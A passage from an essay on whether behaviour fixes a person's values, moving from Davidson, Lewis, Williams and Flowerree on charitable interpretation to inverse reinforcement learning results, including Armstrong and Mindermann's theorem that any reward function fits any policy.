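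Ludwig replies that a second desire explains the case equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing his skill is worth 10 to the player and winning is worth 4. Fair play gives him a 0.9 chance of improving and a 0.5 chance of winning, so it scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 11. Unnerving his opponent gives him a 0.1 chance of improving and a 0.8 chance of winning, so it scores 4.2. He plays fair, and when he says it is good to develop one's skill, he is expressing the stronger desire. This explains what he does, but it works less well for a player who feels no temptation at all, since on these numbers winning by unnerving his opponent still has some appeal.

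Ludwig has two further objections, which would stand even if Myers were right about chess. One is that people could use a word to guide their conduct as we use "wrong", but apply it on quite different principles. An interpreter could recognise the word from its role in their lives without accepting any of those principles. The other is that a community might lack most of our moral concepts. Ludwig imagines sociopaths who settle on an island and raise sociopathic children, until most of our moral vocabulary has died out there. He thinks visitors would have no great difficulty understanding the islanders, although the two groups would agree only about prudence and what counts as good evidence.

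Davidson could answer that the islanders still want food, shelter and relief from pain, so they share basic values with the visitors. But in that case people can understand each other without sharing any values we would call moral.

### How much has to be shared

Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, finds a similar limit while accepting Davidson's whole theory of mind. If we can attribute attitudes only to agents whose attitudes largely fit together, then everyone with a mind must be committed to consistency and to taking the means to his ends. Beyond this core, the theory requires a lot of agreement but does not specify what the agreement must be about. An agent could lack any particular value of ours if he agreed with us about enough other things. Even someone who wanted a saucer of mud might be intelligible if the rest of his attitudes were in order. Davidson says that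 fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role when we work out what people want.

Lillehammer also doubts that shared standards would settle most moral disputes, for three reasons. People who agree on a standard may need a further value judgement to apply it. For example, they may agree that whether to compliment someone depends partly on whether it would do him good, but disagree about what is good for him. There may also be more than one reasonable way to extend an old concept to a new kind of case. And people who use a concept competently often dispute the standards themselves. Communists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, but their agreement on the word does not help resolve their conflict. We could say that each group has a different concept of justice, but they would still have to decide which concept to act on.

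Lillehammer concludes that Davidson's argument leaves open whether an indefinite range of value judgements, including typical moral ones, have a fixed truth value. This weakens the comparison between values and facts. A remote mountain has a definite height even though people can converse without agreeing on it, whereas Davidson's argument applies only to the values people must share to understand each other at all.

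This is partly good for the interpreter, because charity does not force her to attribute many of her own moral views to the agent. But it also does not help her find out the values she most wants to know about. It lets her infer that the man refusing a blood transfusion dislikes pain, which she could have guessed, but not whether he puts God before his life.

Pascal Engel, in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), finds the argument harder to make for desires than for beliefs, partly because desires are less closely connected with each other. Someone who believes that a cloud is passing over the sun presumably also believes that opaque things can block light, but someone who wants an ice cream need not want a strawberry one. Engel thinks Davidson therefore has to rely on the desires people have because they judge something to be good. People would then have to agree about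 what is good, but Engel, like Lillehammer, points out that the criteria for settling a dispute about justice are themselves in dispute.

Engel quotes an early essay in which Davidson says the interpreter will try to find the agent "a lover of the good (all by our own lights it goes without saying)". Such a principle guides interpretation but does not guarantee that interpreters' values will converge. Engel concludes that the argument falls short of moral realism. Any objectivity it gives to values comes from agreement among interpreters, not from facts about reasons that hold independently of them.

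In a 1989 remark that Lillehammer quotes, David Lewis called a similar link between mind and value "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". This is consistent with his earlier rule that interpreters should represent Karl as desiring what he ought to desire, because Lewis defended that rule as a matter of going by our own opinion, and an opinion can guide an interpreter without being correct. If everybody shared some wicked value, interpreters would find it in everyone they met, and it would still be wicked. Davidson accepts that agreement does not make a value correct. For beliefs, he could get from agreement to truth because he thought that our plainest beliefs are about the things that cause them. He needs the same connection with causes for values, and Ludwig's objection damages that part of his argument most.

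### Where the interpreter's ethics can enter

Davidson may be right about how interpreters have to work even if he is wrong about objectivity. If an interpreter uses her own values as a guide, they can affect the result in three ways.

An interpreter may refuse to consider a desire because she cannot see how anybody could have it. The judge in the Rochdale caesarean case came close to this with the woman who said she would rather die. Davidson's theory offers some protection against this. In a passage Lillehammer quotes, Davidson says that attitudes are never irrational in themselves, only as parts of a larger pattern. The judge should therefore have asked what else the woman believed and wanted before deciding that her stated preference made no sense.

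The interpreter's ethics can also affect whether she treats an odd act as a mistake or as evidence of an odd value. Davidson describes a similar choice about speech. Someone who says something strange may be using words unusually, reasoning badly or making a gross error of fact, and Davidson admits that there may be no single correct answer. With actions, the interpreter must also consider that the agent may value something she does not. Charity about desires counts against this reading, but other evidence can outweigh it. Davidson says that if an interpretation fits well elsewhere, we may be forced to conclude that someone wants what we hate.

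The odder an interpreter finds a value, the more strongly charity counts against attributing it to someone. Davidson adds that we usually find disagreement about general principles harder to understand than disagreement about particular acts. A surgeon may easily understand a patient who thinks this operation is not worth the pain, but be baffled by one who thinks survival unimportant. The surgeon will then be more inclined to look for a mistake in the second patient's thinking, whether or not there is one.

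Finally, the interpreter may identify the desire correctly but misjudge its strength. In the religious patient's reward function, we set the penalty for taking blood at 10 points and the value of living at 1, but any penalty above 0.9 would have led to the same refusal. An interpreter who cares little for religion might guess that the penalty is 1, and a devout one might guess 10. If the birth of a child then doubled the value he put on living, the first interpreter would expect him to accept the transfusion and the second would expect him to refuse again. They could find out who was right by seeing what he did, but until then their guesses may reflect their own priorities more than his.

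### The reasons there are and the reasons an interpreter accepts

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams developed a theory on which an interpreter's ethics can affect what she says about an agent without affecting what is true of him. He restates the theory and proposes a change to it in *Affect, desire and interpretation* (2023).

On Williams's theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that best rationalises how he is disposed to act, given his evidence. This requires more than consistency. The person's beliefs should be justified by his evidence, and he should have good reasons, including moral reasons, for what he does. For example, Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white. We could describe him as preferring it by as much as he prefers sitting in a warm room to being tortured to death, and perhaps still predict all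 his choices. On his theory that description is false, because it makes his desires unreasonable. In the version he states, coherence comes first, and the reasonableness of the desires then decides between the remaining interpretations. He also mentions a version in which a slightly less coherent interpretation can be correct if it makes the desires more reasonable.

The definition refers to the reasons the agent has, not to an interpreter. An interpreter with mistaken ethics can therefore be wrong about what a man wants, just as she can be wrong about his height. If the Witness and the atheist give incompatible accounts of the refusal, neither account is correct merely because it fits the ethics of whoever gave it.

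This helps the surgeon less than it might seem to, because he can only look for the reading that best fits the actual reasons by looking for the one that best fits what he thinks those reasons are. If his ethics changed while his evidence stayed the same, he would still attribute different values to the patient. The theory implies only that one of his two answers would be wrong.

It does give him reason to be less certain. Suppose that duty and fear explain the refusal equally well, and duty is the better interpretation only if religious faith gives people good reason to refuse blood. A surgeon who is 30 per cent confident that it does should be about 30 per cent confident that the man is acting from duty. He should therefore not dismiss the religious reading just because he does not share the religion.

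By the same reasoning, if a theologian persuaded the surgeon that faith does give people such reasons, the surgeon would have to become more confident that the patient was acting from duty, even though he had learned nothing new about the patient. Williams could reply that this happens only where the patient's evidence and dispositions don't settle whether he was acting from duty, but those are the cases in which an interpreter most needs help.

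The theory also depends on some things being worth wanting independently of what people happen to want. If nothing is, the theory gives no way to choose between equally coherent interpretations. If Lillehammer is right that many moral questions have no determinate answer, some questions about what a person wants may have none either.

Charitable interpretation also risks flattering the agent. Suppose everything a man is disposed to do fits both a decent motive and a cruel one. An interpreter who looks for the most reasonable desires will attribute the decent motive to him, and on this theory she will be right. People who think a man could be cruel without it ever affecting what he is disposed to do will see this as an objection.

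### Comparing one person's desires with another's

Williams points out that we often compare the strength of different people's desires. If two friends plan to exercise together and one would rather run while the other would rather walk, it seems fair to do what the person with the stronger preference wants. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, such as when they decide whether to raise taxes to pay for early-years education.

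Choices alone cannot show whether one person wants something more than another does, because they do not determine the unit or zero point of each person's desirability scale. Suppose Ann's score for walking is 5 and Bob's is 3. Adding 10 to all of Bob's scores would not change his choices, but it would make his desire to walk appear stronger than Ann's.

In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values" (1986), Davidson imagines a woman selling her house, with two interested buyers who have similar incomes and commitments. One is willing to pay more, so she concludes that he wants the house more. If she then sells to him because his desire is stronger, Davidson thinks her seemingly factual judgement may only amount to treating his willingness to pay as a reason to favour him, which is a value judgement.

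The economist John Harsanyi argued that comparisons of different people's satisfaction are factual. He said that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, it would be bad science to suppose that they get different amounts of satisfaction from the same thing. Where they behave differently, we can look for the cause. One man may accept lower wages than another because he is stronger and finds the work less unpleasant. Davidson replies that the comparison explains nothing. Each man's own preferences already predict which wages he will accept, and the predictions stay the same if we rescale only one man's desires.

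Frederic Schick suggested giving everyone's best outcome one score and everyone's worst outcome another. Davidson regards this as a decision about how to treat people fairly, so we cannot use it to find out whose desire is in fact stronger.

His own answer is that an interpreter has a basis for comparison before she starts comparing. To find out what each buyer wants, the seller had to match his desires to her own, so she has already related both men to the same standard. This standard consists of the values that guide all her choices, so she did not choose it, and she can use it without making any further moral judgement.

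This may explain why people compare desires so readily, but it does not show that they compare them correctly. A seller with different values would start from a different standard, unless everyone's basic values are as similar as Davidson believes. He also says little about how matching the things people want would determine how strongly they want them, and he does not claim to have a method for deciding hard cases.

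Williams describes a case in which an interpreter who looked for the most reasonable desires would go wrong. Bob hates almost everything, including running, and always chooses whatever he hates least. His near-double loves almost everything and chooses whatever he loves most. They have had almost identical lives, rank their options in the same order, and make the same choices. The double wants to go running more than Bob does. But since the two men have the same evidence and apparently the same reasons, the most reasonable interpretation gives them equally strong desires. Williams considers this a problem for his own 2020 theory. An interpreter who used herself as the standard could make the same mistake, since she might assume Bob enjoyed running about as much as she did.

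To solve the problem, Williams adds the two men's feelings to the facts that an interpretation has to fit. Running is unpleasant for Bob and pleasant for his double, which is a real difference even though it never affects what they choose. The philosopher Adam Pautz had suggested something similar in a review of the 2020 book. Williams assumes that everyone's feelings lie within the same range, so that one person's pleasure can be compared with another's. If he is right, there is a fact about who wants to run more, but an interpreter who knows only what the two men choose cannot discover it.

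### Charity between unequal people

In "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", Davidson warns against confusing his principle with the moral advice to look for generous motives in other people. He says we can choose whether to follow that advice only once we understand them fairly well. Flowerree is concerned mainly with the moral advice and sets aside Davidson's account of meaning. But some of her examples raise a difficulty for any interpreter who relies on their own sense of what is true and reasonable.

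Flowerree agrees with Williams that when I interpret another person, the standard is goodness itself, and I may be wrong about it. She pays more attention than he does to how I would find out. Among equals, other people can tell me that I have misjudged someone, and I may suffer for it if I don't listen. An interpreter who has power over the people she interprets can often ignore them without suffering much for it.

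One of Flowerree's examples is Christine Blasey Ford, who testified in 2018 that Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her when they were in high school. He denied it. Some people responded that she sincerely believed what she said, or that somebody had assaulted her but probably not Kavanaugh. These responses portrayed her as honest and coherent without accusing him of anything, but they implied that she was wrong about her main claim. Flowerree argues that calling someone ignorant can seem charitable because it does not blame her, yet it can do serious harm if it means that nobody believes her. Charity could not settle whom to believe, because a fully charitable reading of either person's testimony required an uncharitable reading of the other's.

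She also describes a male professor who takes a strong interest in a promising female graduate student and offers her compliments and opportunities. A charitable colleague sees kindness, while a more suspicious one wonders whether he is grooming her. If the charitable colleague is wrong, the student will suffer. That risk is a good reason to keep an eye on the professor, but it is not evidence about what he wants.

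Flowerree's discussion of stereotypes bears more directly on whether an interpretation is accurate. People who expect a female teacher to be nurturing may call her something insulting when she is not, as if she had a fault of character, though they would think a man who behaved the same way was merely absent-minded. They may think they are only describing her. An interpreter who looked for the most sensible reading by her own standards would not notice the error, because the stereotype would be part of those standards.

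Grandy's principle of humanity might not help her either. To imagine herself in the teacher's position, she would need to know how people treat the teacher and what the teacher has learned to expect from them. People in powerful groups often lack this kind of knowledge about everyone else. Flowerree cites the philosopher Karen Jones on one version of the problem, in which someone from a marginalised group reports something that sounds implausible. Jones proposes that a listener from a dominant group should distrust her own sense of what is plausible before she doubts the speaker.

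Flowerree also predicts that people will call for charity mainly towards powerful members of their own group, and forget it when they judge outsiders or low-status members. She points to how churches, politicians and philosophers have responded to accusations of abuse. These examples show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is, because she does not count how often people in either position receive the benefit of the doubt.

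## Proofs about what behaviour can and cannot determine

Lewis expected several interpretations to fit the same person, but he never worked out how different they could be. Computer scientists have since proved results about this, because they want machines to learn people's values by watching them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the basic problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer searches for the policy that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the computer observes the policy and searches for the reward function.

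Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, meaning that it understands its surroundings and never makes a mistake. Even under this extremely charitable assumption about its reasoning, the agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function.

### What a perfectly rational agent leaves open

Ng and Russell found a test for whether a policy is optimal for a given reward function. In every state, following the policy must earn at least as much as taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the test like this:

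(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for arriving in each state. Pπ and Pa contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The agent multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it waits. The expression (I − γPπ)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Because the test consists of inequalities, many reward functions usually pass it, and a reward function of all zeros always does.

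Some of these reward functions differ only in their unit and zero point, as desirabilities do in Savage's theorem. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational ambiguity and consider it superficial. It is harmless if we only want to predict one agent's choices, but we saw with Ann and Bob that units matter when we compare two agents.

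*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, adds that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if it cannot change how long the agent keeps acting. A commuter who loses a point for every minute of travel prefers a 30-minute route to a 50-minute one. Adding 2 points per minute gives her a net 30 points on the short route and 50 on the long one, so she would prefer the long one. Amin and Singh avoid this problem because their agents never stop.

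Amin and Singh also class the all-zero reward function as representational. An agent with this reward function cares about nothing and may do anything, so it may happen to behave exactly like an agent with definite wants, and no experiment can rule this out. They therefore let an algorithm give any answer for an agent that cares about nothing, but require it to be right about all others.

More evidence can remove the remaining ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental. Suppose a mouse always runs to cheese when it could have gone to water or an empty box, and we know it likes the empty box least. We can score cheese at 1 and the empty box at 0, but we don't know where water falls between them. A psychologist could build a maze in which one arm leads to water, and the other leads to cheese half the time and to the empty box otherwise. If the mouse chooses water, water is worth at least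 0.5 to it. Raising the chance of cheese to three quarters would narrow the range again, and each further maze could halve the remaining range.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely set the probabilities of where each action leads needs only a few experiments to recover the agent's reward function, apart from its units. An experimenter with a limited choice of environments can still do nearly as well as possible by picking the most informative one each time.

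### Every reward function fits every policy

These experiments work only if the mouse is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and asked what an interpreter could learn about an agent that might have any planner. A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, so p(R) = π. They assumed that their interpreter knew the environment and the agent's whole policy, including anything the agent would say, so no further observation could help.

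The first theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function we give it.

The psychologist can't resolve this ambiguity with any maze, because a mouse that likes cheese and always chooses the best option available would behave exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst.

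Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because none of them resembles a sensible account of a person. The smallest example is an agent that chooses once between A and B, with rewards between −1 and 1, and picks A.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards |
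| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |

For an agent that makes many choices, the greedy planner's reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

Suppose a helper has to make the same choice for the agent. The helper's regret is the best available score on the agent's true reward function minus the score the helper gets. If the helper copies the agent and picks A, the agent may be one that always picks the worse option, with true rewards of −1 for A and 1 for B, and the regret is then 1 − (−1) = 2. Picking B could also give a regret of 2, since the true rewards may be 1 for A and −1 for B.

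A helper who tosses a coin has an expected score of 0 in both cases, so the regret is 1. No other method guarantees less, because a helper who picks A with probability q has a regret of 2q in the first case and 2(1 − q) in the second, and at least one of these is 1 or more. The helper therefore minimises its worst-case regret by ignoring everything the agent did.

The same holds for longer problems. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human irrationality. A reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought this part added little and advised emphasising the result about simplicity. The bound also concerns the worst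 case. It shows that behaviour cannot rule out agents who want the opposite of what they pursue, but it gives us no reason to think such agents are common.

### Whether to prefer the simplest explanation

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The theory that a mouse hates cheese but always fails to avoid it sounds complicated, so we might expect this measure to count against it.

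A preference for shorter programs counts only slightly against the three degenerate pairs. A program that produces the true planner and reward function can apply one to the other to get the policy, and a short piece of extra code can then construct any of the degenerate pairs from that policy. Each of them therefore needs at most slightly more code than the true pair, or than any other pair that fits. An interpreter can also reverse the true pair by negating both the planner and the reward function. The two minus signs cancel, so the reversed pair produces the same policy from a program of nearly the same length.

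Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results only for programming languages they call reasonable. Program lengths depend on the language, and someone could design one in which the symbol 0 stood for the true pair and every other pair took millions of symbols. They count a language as reasonable if the extra code never adds more than a small amount, c. This definition makes the proofs short, but it doesn't establish how small c is in the languages people use. They argue informally that it is small, since a program can find the highest reward with a simple loop.

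Even a small c could matter. If each extra bit of code halves the probability we give to an explanation, then an explanation 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely. Proving that the degenerate pairs come within c of the simplest explanation is therefore not enough to show that we should believe them. The reviewer raised a similar worry about the draft and asked for limits on the constant, but expected the central claim to hold.

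The argument is stronger for the reversed pair. The true pair may have a shorter or longer program than its reverse depending on whether the programming language makes it easier to search for the highest number or the lowest. An interpreter can't learn about the agent from a difference in length that comes from the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs also depends on the claim that any reasonable account of a human being is much more complex than those pairs. They call this claim a conjecture and give three mostly qualitative arguments for it.

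Human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how large this effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The person's policy already includes what they would pay in each case, but not which of those payments reflects what the chocolate is worth to them.

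People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People even describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a division of someone's policy into a planner and a reward function contains information about the person who made it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked. If this is right, two interpreters could know everything a person would ever do and still disagree about that person's values because of differences between the two of them.

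Their remaining argument, which they accept is not proof, is that philosophers and economists have spent a very long time looking for a simple way to divide policies and have not found one.

### An agent with three buttons

In the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent so simple that we can know everything about how it works. It can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press button X. The agent starts by pressing button 0 and switches to the other button whenever the outsider presses X. After a large number of turns, it shuts off.

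Suppose it runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. The agent presses button 0 six times and button 1 four times. Armstrong suggests three reward functions:

- A point for each press of button 0. The agent scores 6, and X was something like coercive brain surgery, which made it act against its values.
- A point for each press of button 1. The agent scores 4, and X released it from an annoying obligation.
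- A point for each press of button 0 before the switch and each press of button 1 after it. The agent scores 10, and X changed what gives it pleasure.

Each of these would lead a well-meaning outsider to treat the agent differently. On the first, he should leave X alone; on the second, he should have pressed it at the start; and on the third, whether he presses it makes no difference. The patient who accepts blood only under a sedative raises the same question.

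One reader replied that the agent has no values at all, and compared it to a retractable pen, which leaves marks on paper until somebody presses a button but has no preferences. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially unexamined ones, also shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. The reader then proposed attributing a reward function to an agent if it works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the action whose predicted result scores highest, as a chess program does.

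This restriction is sensible, but it requires knowing how the agent works as well as how it behaves, and even that may not be enough. Another reader imagined chess programs that would rather keep their bishops than win. Armstrong asked whether such a program wants to keep its bishops, or wants to win but has a programming error that makes it overvalue them. Its code might contain the same high number for a bishop in both cases.

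The second reader also suggested assuming that agents learn. A toddler offered a cricket and a cupcake may put the cricket in his mouth and cry. If by the fiftieth time he reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, he probably prefers cupcakes. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and it rules out a toddler who gets steadily better at choosing what he hates. But someone with an addiction may also take a drug more and more reliably while thinking that he should not.

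### Whether Kasparov was trying to lose

Stuart Russell questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees that Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue. We know this because we know what a world champion cares about and what $700,000 is worth. Armstrong himself once tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to encourage her without making it obvious, but failed because she could not see the trick he had left open for her. He is fairly sure that Kasparov would not play his best either if he were playing his own daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Armstrong argues that a machine would have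 to get this kind of knowledge from somewhere, since real and Monopoly dollars are both just coloured pieces of paper or cloth. He thinks language models could supply it.

Russell could answer that the rest of Kasparov's behaviour provides the context. Kasparov trained for years, and he spent his real dollars but not his Monopoly ones, which would be good evidence against the theory that he was trying to lose one game and was otherwise normal. It would not be evidence against the fully reversed pair, on which he also hated training and wanted to be poor. We reject that pair because of an assumption about people that we bring to the evidence.

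One reader of Armstrong's post thought that evolution could replace such assumptions. Natural selection produced humans, so their rewards should correlate with reproductive success and their decision-making should be fairly efficient. This is evidence that does not come from watching the person. But natural selection acts on what creatures do, so it would not remove a creature that wanted to starve but always failed and ate as well as any other. To exclude such a creature, we have to assume something about which mechanisms evolution is likely to build.

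### Why people agree about each other

People do seem to read values from behaviour. Someone can watch what a friend does, say what the friend wants and predict what the friend will do next, and the friend will often agree. If the theorem is correct, this success needs an explanation.

Armstrong's explanation is that people share a capacity for empathy, which they use to estimate what others want, and a capacity for prediction, which relies on these estimates. Because people inherited much the same capacities, two observers will usually reach similar conclusions about a third person. That person will reach a similar conclusion about himself, although he also has access to his own deliberations. Armstrong is not surprised that the predictions succeed, since the two capacities evolved together.

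This explains why the three people agree, but it doesn't show that their attributions are true. If they all make the same assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence for those assumptions. Successful prediction can't show that the attributions are true either, because every pair that fits the policy predicts the same behaviour. The man's own agreement is stronger evidence if he can observe his motives directly, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of themselves also vary and have blind spots.

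Armstrong expects shared empathy to work well in ordinary situations and badly in strange ones, such as when people have altered their own minds or the agent is an artificial intelligence. He also thinks programmers rely on it without noticing. For example, to train a clickbait detector, they collect headlines that people are likely to click on but would not really want to read. The clicks are facts about behaviour, but the programmers have to judge what readers want. Armstrong accepts this as long as they realise others may judge differently.

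### Values as a coarse description

Another critic objected that the proof treats values as a hidden property with no connection to anything we can observe. The critic compared values to the files on a computer's disk. A physicist who simulated every particle in the computer would never need to mention files. If nothing connected the word "files" with the particles, the physicist could attribute any files to the computer, and Armstrong's reasoning would prove that computers have no files. But talking about files helps people make useful predictions, and so does talking about values.

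This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that human beings have no values, as Armstrong does at the start of his blog post. It does not refute the theorem, because the critic has to add a connection. He suggests that files are whatever appears when we click on the file viewer, and that a person's actual action serves their values better than most of the actions they could have taken.

The second suggestion excludes two of the three degenerate pairs. An indifferent agent's action serves its values no better than any other action would, and an anti-greedy agent's action serves them worst. But the greedy planner, paired with a reward for whatever the agent does, passes perfectly. The comparison also fails where people disagree. Nobody disputes what the file viewer should display, because engineers designed it, but no such authority can tell the hospital whether a patient's refusal shows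 what he values.

### Normative assumptions and charity

Armstrong and Mindermann call any assumption that excludes some of these pairs normative, because it concerns which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Charity is one such assumption. The critic's suggestion about actions resembles Lewis's rationalisation principle, but it fails to exclude the pair in which the agent wants to do whatever it happens to do. Lewis would have called that pair unintelligible, since such a desire is at least as odd as a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The mathematics therefore supports his view that an interpreter needs charity about desires as well as about reasoning.

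Davidson would probably reject Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, because he would not regard an agent that always did what it least wanted as having wants at all. If he is right, the anti-greedy pair describes no agent. But his objection excludes only agents who are irrational about nearly everything, so the hospital cannot use it to determine whether its patient refuses blood out of duty or fear.

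A normative assumption can also be uncharitable. If we assume that the digits of a buyer's social security number have no bearing on what chocolate is worth to him, we attribute a mistake to him when his payments track those digits. The payments alone cannot rule out that he likes prices that resemble his number.

An assumption can also be simpler than the values it helps to find. Armstrong describes a rule that searches a program's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that picks actions by those scores. If it finds both, it takes the scores to be the agent's reward function. This short rule could correctly identify an enormously complex reward function. It would find nothing in a human brain, but Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate rule that would work on one.

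*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough and considers learning the planner from agents whose reward functions are already known. A researcher could pay volunteers to win a game, see what mistakes they make, and allow for the same mistakes when interpreting other behaviour. But this assumes that the volunteers want only the money and that they make the same kinds of mistake outside the game.

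Armstrong thinks he differs mainly in emphasis from people who call the missing assumptions obvious. They say the assumptions are true because they match our intuitions, while he says we choose them for that reason. The difference hardly matters when we interpret Kasparov's behaviour, since everyone makes the same assumptions about him. It matters more when a surgeon and a Jehovah's Witness find different things obvious.

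### What remains unknown if the agent is rational

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people are rational, apart from influences the economist cannot see, and have studied how much this leaves undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economists' work with that of computer scientists and finds the same problem in both fields. For example, if an agent has two possible actions in each of ten situations, its policy is ten probabilities. But by Rawat and Rust's count, its rewards, its beliefs about what its actions lead to and the rate at which it discounts the future come to 211 unknown numbers.

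Economists often narrow the possibilities by assuming rational expectations, a strict version of Davidson's correspondence in which people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can also assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted to win the game and inferred his beliefs about his chances from the direction of his serves.

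*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an interpreter who leaves out one of the agent's beliefs may attribute that belief's effects to the reward function. A driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will appear to dislike the bridge. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, and examines what the agent might do in new situations given that uncertainty.

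Even with correct beliefs, an agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its rewards. Suppose a woman takes the coast road to visit her mother instead of the inland road to visit her brother. Here are two accounts of her, with invented numbers.

| | Coast road | Mother's company | Inland road | Brother's company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Account 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

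Both accounts give the first trip 3 points and the second trip 2, so they predict the same choice. Account 2 adds 5 points when she sets out towards her mother and subtracts them when she arrives. Researchers call this potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents who usually but not always choose the better option, behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward function except for potential shaping and changes to cases that never occur.

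If the mother and brother swap houses, the accounts predict different trips. On account 1, the woman takes the inland road to her mother, while on account 2 she takes the coast road to her brother, which scores 7. Her next trip would show which account was wrong. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. They also report that some predictions about new environments are the same on every account that fits the observed behaviour, so an interpreter does not always need to know which account is true.

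Economists who can observe only one environment usually assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. For example, a study of people reading serial fiction assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. In their extreme example, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. This reward fits any behaviour, much like the greedy planner's reward for whatever the agent does.

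*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how the ambiguity differs between three models of choice, one perfectly rational and two noisy. All these results depend on the chosen model being correct.

Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the behaviour and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep every reward function that fits and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most the action could fall short of the best one under any of them. They also use this regret to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the decision. In the choice between A and B, their method recommends the coin toss, with a worst-case regret of 1. If we assume that the agent picks the better option, only reward functions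 that favour A remain, and the helper can pick A with no regret.

When the task is to name a single reward function, the answer with the smallest worst-case error may be one that does not fit the evidence. If we know that somebody either loves opera (a reward of 1) or hates it (a reward of −1), then a guess of 0 is certain to be wrong by 1, but a guess of 1 or −1 could be wrong by 2.

### Whether an observer can detect bias without intervening

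In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study the narrower question of whether an AI system can tell from a user's choices that she is biased. In their model, the user repeatedly chooses between options of unknown quality. Each time, she draws a random guess of each option's quality from her current beliefs, picks the option with the highest guess, and updates her beliefs based on how well it seemed to turn out.

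Suppose a person is choosing between restaurants, and she remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half of the bad meals as good. A restaurant that serves good meals 40 per cent of the time will seem to her to serve them 70 per cent of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and one that serves them 60 per cent of the time will seem to serve them 80 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices follow exactly the same probabilities as those of an unbiased person with the same initial beliefs whose restaurants really serve good meals 70 and 80 per cent of the time. An observer who sees where she eats but not how good the meals are can never tell the two people apart, though one who also sees the quality of the meals can. In simulations of up to 800 choices without that information, several statistical methods gave the right answer about 50 per cent of the time,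 no better than guessing.

This bias is fixed, but confirmation bias gets stronger as the user becomes more confident. The more she expects a good meal, the more likely she is to overlook a bad one. She may then settle permanently on a poor restaurant. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

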